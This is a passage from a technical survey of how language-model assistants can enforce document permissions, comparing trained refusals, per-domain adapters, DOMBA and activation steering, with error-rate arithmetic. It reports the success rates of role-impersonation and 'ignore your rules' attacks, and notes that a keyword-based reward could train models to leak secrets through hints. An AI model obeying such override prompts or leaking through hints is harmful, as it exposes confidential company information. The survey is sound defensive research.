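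Permissions also change faster than companies retrain models. A promotion is easy to handle, because the sign-in system supplies the new role and the model applies what it has learned about that role. Changing what a role may see is harder. If the prompt contains the permissions, as in the database experiments, an administrator can edit them, although fine-tuned Mistral performed poorly on databases it had not trained on. If the permissions exist only in the training examples, the company has to retrain the model. A model that has learned to refuse analysts' questions about the closure would keep refusing after the directors had announced it. Almheiri and colleagues leave changes of role after training to future research. *Permit* and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) both object that training a separate variant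 for each role costs more as roles multiply.

Even a small error rate leads to disclosures if people ask often enough. If each forbidden request has a chance p of getting an answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a false permit rate of 1%, fifty attempts give 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

| False permit rate | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
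|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 7%, as for fine-tuned Mistral on Spider | 52% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The attempts don't have to come from one persistent person. Fifty analysts who have heard the same rumour might each ask once.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A model set to always choose the most likely word will normally give the same reply to the same prompt, so asking again achieves nothing. If all fifty attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of a disclosure stays at 1%. The chance can't exceed 50 × 1% = 50%, however the attempts are related. Most assistants choose their words partly at random, and GPT-5 revealed different facts on different runs of one prompt in *CIMemories*, so repeating a question can give another chance of disclosure.

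A company can estimate the error rate by testing, but confirming a low rate takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 independent forbidden requests with no leaks, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. For a rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. The result applies only to requests like those in the test. For example, a test on Spider would have made Mistral look far better than it was on BIRD.

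Fazlija and colleagues offer something closer to a mathematical guarantee. They consider a model trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, and an adversary who tries to guess a restricted fact. The adversary's advantage, which is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certainty, is at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Here ε is the privacy parameter and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit is about 0.46. But the proof compares models whose training data differs by one record. In the game the paper uses to define a leak, the restricted record is in the document store and reaches the model through a search. Private training doesn't stop a model from copying a salary out of its prompt, so the limit doesn't cover an assistant that has retrieved the salary or the reorganisation plan.

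### Where no written rule exists

These are good reasons not to replace a permission filter with a trained model. The best argument for training is that a filter needs a rule, and no rule covers much of what people keep quiet at work. When a director asks the assistant to write a cheerful update to the whole department, every file check passes because the director is allowed to open the plan. The assistant has to infer, without a rule, that the June closure doesn't belong in the message.

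Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to make that kind of judgement. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer doesn't have to write a model answer for every case. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote about 700 short scenarios in which an assistant has to send a message, with a list of the information that the task requires and a list of what the recipient should not get. The model reasons about whether each item is appropriate and then writes the message, which receives the score

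reward = required items included / all required items − restricted items included / all restricted items

A reply in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose the director's update needs four facts and should leave out two restricted ones. A message with all four needed facts and neither restricted fact scores 1. One with three needed facts and one restricted fact scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An empty message and a message with all six facts both score 0, so a model can't do well by always refusing or always disclosing everything.

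The researchers then tested the trained models on PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The leakage figures come from *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, an account of the work by Microsoft researchers.

| Model | Own test, all required and no restricted items: before | Own test: after training | PrivacyLens leakage: before | PrivacyLens leakage: prompt to reason first | PrivacyLens leakage: after training |
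|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% | 73.4% | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% | 48.4% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 62.5% | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% |

After training, three of the four models leaked much less on tasks unlike those they were trained on, an encouraging result after the poor transfer from Spider to BIRD. Prompting Mistral to reason had reduced its leaks slightly more than training did, but the model also withheld information the tasks needed, and its helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale up to 3. With training, its helpfulness was 1.84. Llama's overall leakage did not improve. It was the least helpful of the four models before training, which may explain why it leaked so little. Among its helpful replies, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

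With a stronger model, a good prompt may work as well as training. Microsoft also describes PrivacyChecker, which prompts a model to list each flow of information in a task, with its sender, recipient and subject, and decide whether to allow it. Without training, it reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. The reduction was smaller for OpenAI's o3 in live tasks with three tools, from 28.6% to 16.7%. Lan's dissertation proposes testing combinations of training and outside checks, and leaves models larger than 14 billion parameters to later work.

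The reward program finds restricted items by matching keywords, so it can miss hints that reveal company secrets. An update that advised analysts to "make other plans for the summer" would lose no points, so training could even favour hints over plain statements. A second model could judge the meaning instead, but it would make mistakes of its own.

Someone also has to decide what is restricted. GPT-4 did so in these experiments, without information about what a particular company's directors consider confidential. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to comply with privacy and safety regulations, but no regulation covers when to tell a team that it will close. A company would have to collect examples from its own staff, who may disagree, and revise the examples as its customs change.

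How those examples are labeled also determines whether training can help with an overshared file. If the company labels them from its recorded permissions, and the plan is open to everyone by mistake, the model learns to share it with the analyst. If managers label them by what they intended people to know, the model may withhold the plan even though the filter allows it.

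## Keeping restricted knowledge separate inside one model

A permission filter can't keep the reorganisation plan from the analyst if the model learned about it in fine-tuning, because there is no passage to remove. The company could keep restricted documents out of training and make them available only through a filtered search. But Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *DOMBA* that a model may not learn an organisation's terminology and writing style from search alone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train on restricted documents while keeping their contents from people who aren't allowed to read them.

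### One model for each access level

The safest arrangement is a separate model for each access level, so that the analysts' model never learns from the plan. But many models cost more than one, and each learns from only a fraction of the documents.

Segal and colleagues measured how much worse models predict text when each access level has its own model. They treated each of 50 films as an access level, with its reviews as the documents, and did the same with recipes for ten types of dish. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. On new recipes of the permitted type, the separate models had a perplexity of 27.9, against 15.6 for one model trained on everything. On film reviews, the figures were 54.2 and 41.6. The models had only 117 million parameters, and a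 modern model might lose less because it starts with much more general knowledge.

### Adapters for separate groups of documents

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one layer of a model uses a grid of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner grids:

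W′ = W + BA

If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many as W contains. Software can include BA for one request and leave it out of the next, so a single large model can serve many groups.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses adapters for access control. The method trains one adapter for each security domain, a group of documents that require the same credentials. When the analyst asks a question, the sign-in system looks up the analyst's domains and attaches them to the question. The software then computes the answer with the original model and the analysts' adapter, while the directors' adapter stays off.

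Their design counts a response as relevant to a requester's domains if the model produces it with the weights trained on those domains, plus any weights that belong to no domain. Relevance in this sense has nothing to do with helpfulness. Access control is correct if every response to every requester is relevant. The definition specifies only the weights that the model should use, but the protection comes from leaving out all other domains' weights, which the design also ensures.

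The proof of correctness relies on how the software routes data. During training, each document changes only its own domain's adapter. When a user asks a question, the software switches on only the adapters that user is permitted to use. No wording of the question can get around this, because the question doesn't determine which adapters are on. The proof assumes that the sign-in system assigns the right domains and that the original model never learned from restricted documents.

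### Testing the separation

Software can contain mistakes, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose a test, which they call access advantage. An auditor asks a question about one set of domains, first as a user with access to them and then as a user with access only to others. The system passes if

average of [relv(answer, Sᵤ) ⊖ relv(answer, Sᵥ)] ≥ α

Here Sᵤ is the first user's set of domains and Sᵥ is the second's, and the two sets don't overlap. The score relv runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an answer reflects a given set of domains. The symbol ⊖ is a comparison suited to the score, such as subtraction, and α is the threshold for passing. If the directors' adapter answers 60% of questions about the directors' documents correctly and the analysts' adapter answers 10%, the advantage is 0.5.

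When scoring by the share of answers that match the reference word for word, the paper considers an advantage above 0.2 sufficient. This threshold would catch a system that always switches on the wrong adapter, but passing it is weak evidence of secrecy, since a system that gave directors 55% of the answers and analysts 35% would just reach 0.2.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B on five collections of text. With one domain per user, the advantage reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on ten subjects. It was close to zero on PubMedQA, where the ten domains came from automatically sorting one set of medical articles, so the wrong adapter did about as well as the right one.

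A second, more sensitive version of the test uses membership inference attacks, which are used to infer whether a model was trained on a particular text. The result is the chance that a text from the active domain scores higher than one from another domain, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama, the average results on the other four collections were between 0.93 and 1.00, depending on the attack.

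*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) interprets this score the opposite way, treating results above 0.5 as a sign of weak privacy. Its merged adapters scored about 0.61. The first interpretation makes more sense for access control, because a director who can tell that the plan was in the training data was allowed to read it anyway, and the analyst never gets to use the adapter trained on it.

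Jayaraman and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all the data, with a label such as "use domain 1" before each question. The advantage was almost zero, and the membership test performed close to chance. They explain that the labels differed by only a word or two, so the model ignored them. This is a weaker alternative than role-labelled training with refusals, because the training data apparently included no examples in which the wrong label led to a different answer.

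### Users who belong to several domains

A director may be allowed to read documents from many domains, and combining the adapters for those domains is difficult. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods. "Activate" switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their effects, "Merge" combines them into one adapter in advance, and "Union" trains a new adapter on all the documents together. The table shows the access advantage for Llama, measured by exact matches, when each user had access to two domains.

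| Collection | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology, chemistry and computer security) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The figures for Activate and Merge are low because adapters interfere with one another, not because secrets leaked. Users get worse answers about their own documents, which shrinks the gap between users with and without access. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried a more elaborate merging method that preserved the direction of each adapter's changes, but it did no better than plain averaging. Their merged models answered only about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so the comparison is weak evidence about adapters that work well.

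*AdapterSwap*, an earlier design by Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), chooses an adapter for each question. Software ranks the adapters by how closely their documents resemble the question and excludes any that the requester may not use. To test the design, the researchers treated 21 websites as access categories and trained an adapter on each. They then gave four models the first half of a page and measured the perplexity of the second half. Perplexity ranged from 1.9 to 4.2 with access to the right adapter and from 15.2 to 68.0 without it. Averaging the best two adapters worked badly, raising Mistral's perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8 and Gemma's from 3.1 to 588.

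### Combining two models by the smaller probability

Segal and colleagues' method, DOMBA, lets everyone benefit from restricted documents without, in theory, revealing their secrets. It divides the access levels into two halves and trains a model on each. To choose the next word, it combines the two models' probabilities so that a word is likely only if both models give it a high probability. General facts about how the company writes appear in both halves, while a secret plan should appear in only one.

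DOMBA does not compare the raw probabilities. It first divides each one by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities for all words, which gives a relative probability. It then takes the smaller of the two relative probabilities for each word and rescales the results to add up to 100%. (It can also use another average that stays close to the smaller value.)

Suppose the two models have a vocabulary of 1,000 words and have to continue the sentence "In June, the analysts' team will". Only the first model was trained on the plan.

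| Next word | First model | Second model | Relative, first | Relative, second | Smaller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "close" | 80% | 0.1% | about 8,000 | about 2 | about 2 | 0.1% |
| "expand" | 10% | 50% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| Each of the other 998 | 0.01% | 0.05% | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.05% |

The combined model is no more likely to write "close" than the model that never saw the plan. Taking the smaller raw probability would have been less safe, because after rescaling, "close" would have had a probability of 0.5%, five times what the second model gave it.

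Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined model can favour a word. They define a word's exposure as its relative probability in the combined model divided by its relative probability in one of the two original models. When DOMBA uses the minimum,

exposure ≤ √MAE

where MAE, the mean absolute exposure, is the typical factor by which the two models disagree, averaged geometrically over all words. In the example they disagree greatly about "close" but hardly at all about anything else, so the limit is about 1.01. They also prove that no other way of combining two models can guarantee a lower limit.

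The limit applies to each word separately, so if it were 2, a ten-word phrase could become roughly 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. It also restricts only how much more likely restricted documents can make a word, so they can still make a word much less likely. Suppose the first model had given "expand" a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, as it might after training on a plan to close the team. The combined probability of "expand" would then fall from 50% to about 1%. An analyst who asked about several teams might notice that the assistant predicts growth for all but one.

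A director needs the plan, so the company further trains a copy of the second model on the directors' documents. Both models that serve directors have then learned about the closure, so the lower of their two probabilities for "close" is high.

In the tests, DOMBA was nearly as useful to people with permission as a single model trained on all the data, and it revealed much less to people without permission. In the inference attack below, an attacker tries to tell a restricted name or ingredient from a harmless substitute, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

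| Measure | Trained on everything: recipes | Trained on everything: reviews | DOMBA: recipes | DOMBA: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on permitted text | 15.6 | 41.6 | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| Success of the inference attack | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The researchers also planted a random seven-word phrase 30 times in the documents for each access level. After DOMBA training, more than a tenth of all phrases of that length were more likely than the planted one, so nobody could have found it by searching for the model's most likely phrases. The largest exposure of any word in their tests was 4.69 with DOMBA, compared with about 13 billion when they simply averaged the two models. But the attack score was 0.62, so some trace of the restricted data remained.

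DOMBA also needs the two halves to share no secrets. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to meet this condition, because their documents cover diverse topics. A reorganisation is a difficult case because the finance, personnel and property departments may all have documents about it. If finance is in one half and the directors are in the other, both models learn about the closure, and the smaller probability is no longer low.

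### Changing the model's internal activations

Two methods from 2026 alter the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes text, without changing its weights. Both rely on the finding that a permission stated in the prompt shifts the activations in a consistent way.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* averages the activations for sample questions under each permission. It calls each average an anchor. When a new question arrives, the software measures how far the activations are from the requester's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activations h to

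h + α(own anchor − h) − β × sum of (each forbidden anchor − h)

For example, suppose h is a single number, 6, for an analyst's question, with the analysts' anchor at 2, the directors' anchor at 10, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The change is 0.5 × (2 − 6) − 0.1 × (10 − 6) = −2.4, so h becomes 3.6, which is closer to the analysts' anchor and farther from the directors'.

The test had 11,000 questions for five departments and used three small models. Violations fell to between 0.5% and 0.9%, from an already low 2.5% to 4.7% when the prompt contained no permission rules. The measure counted restricted terms, so it could miss a paraphrase. The results are more informative for attacks in which users pretended to have another role. These attacks succeeded about 90% of the time without rules, 28% to 31% with rules in the prompt, and 8% to 10% with steering. Steering made answers 10% to 25% slower. For Gemma,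 it also reduced the score for satisfying permitted requests from 0.81 with written rules to 0.75.

*Permit* learns which changes to make instead of using averages. In Qwen2.5-7B, just 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation between permissions, so Permit changes only a small part of the activations. A grid R picks out that part as z = Rh, and the new activations are

h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z)

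W and b depend on the requester's permission, and training sets them so that the model gives the permitted answer. The test used hospital documents and four roles, each with four levels of access. F1 measures how well the answers matched the permitted facts. The attacks used prompts that instructed the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator.

| Method | Llama: leaks | Llama: F1 | Qwen: leaks | Qwen: F1 | Llama: leaks under attack |
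|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 | not reported |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 | 14.0% |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 | 7.8% |
| Permit, main version | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 | 1.0% |

Permit protected the records much better than written rules and lost little usefulness. However, it gives no formal guarantee, and setting its strength too high also suppresses permitted facts.

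Neither steering method has been shown to protect a secret learned in fine-tuning. Permit's experiment put the records in the prompt, where ordinary software could have removed the forbidden fields before the model read them. The anchor experiment used public models with their original weights.

### Whether the answer depends on the secret

One way to compare these methods is to imagine that the directors had decided to expand the analysts' team and the company had retrained everything on the new plan. If each possible answer to the analyst's question would have exactly the same probability under both plans, the answer can't reveal anything about the plan.

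| Method | Could the analyst's answer change? | What protects the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | No | The analysts' model never learned from the plan |
| One adapter per domain | No | The software leaves out the directors' adapter |
| DOMBA | Yes | A proven limit on how much more likely each word can become |
| Activation steering | Yes | Low leakage in tests |

In AdapterSwap, the software that ranks adapters was trained on samples from every category, so a restricted document could slightly affect which permitted adapter it chooses. A company could avoid this by building each group's ranking only from documents that group is allowed to see.

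Adapters lose their guarantee if the adapter for uncleared requesters was also trained on restricted data. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes adapters for different policies, including full disclosure and the masking of personal details, and requires a key for access to the sensitive knowledge. Masking personal details would not hide a company secret such as the closure.

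### Overlaps, withdrawn access and the number of adapters

Real permissions overlap, and each different list of readers creates another domain. The earlier example of a handbook, planning templates, a budget and the reorganisation plan would have four domains, and a director would belong to all of them. Jayaraman and colleagues found that switching on more than two adapters at once severely damaged the answers. Four Union adapters would instead serve the four groups. Each would be trained only on documents that all its users may open, as Bhatt and colleagues require for any fine-tuned model.

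That is manageable because each group's access includes everything the next group can read. With ten domains and no such order, there are up to 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Most companies would need far fewer, but Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't scale well beyond a handful of domains or support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) merges the responses of several adapters without further training and reports results at least as good as those of leading methods for mixing adapters.

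Dividing the documents also gives each adapter less to learn from. On new SimpleQA questions, Llama with ten separate adapters gave an exactly correct answer 2% of the time, compared with 17% for one adapter trained on all the documents. But on the two largest collections, the separate adapters did about as well as the single one.

Withdrawing a person's access is easy with one adapter per domain. If the analyst moves to another department, the sign-in system stops switching on the old adapter, with no retraining. If the directors restrict a document that the analysts' adapter has learned from, only that adapter needs retraining. Fleshman and colleagues found that this takes up to 80 times less training than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. With Union, the company must retrain every adapter that learned from the document and is still used by people no longer allowed to read it.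 With ten domains, each domain appears in 512 of the 1,023 possible combinations.

Withdrawal takes more work with DOMBA because each of its two main models has learned from about half of the access levels. Steering can change a person's permissions without retraining, but the restricted knowledge stays in the weights, where an attack that gets past the steering can still reach it.
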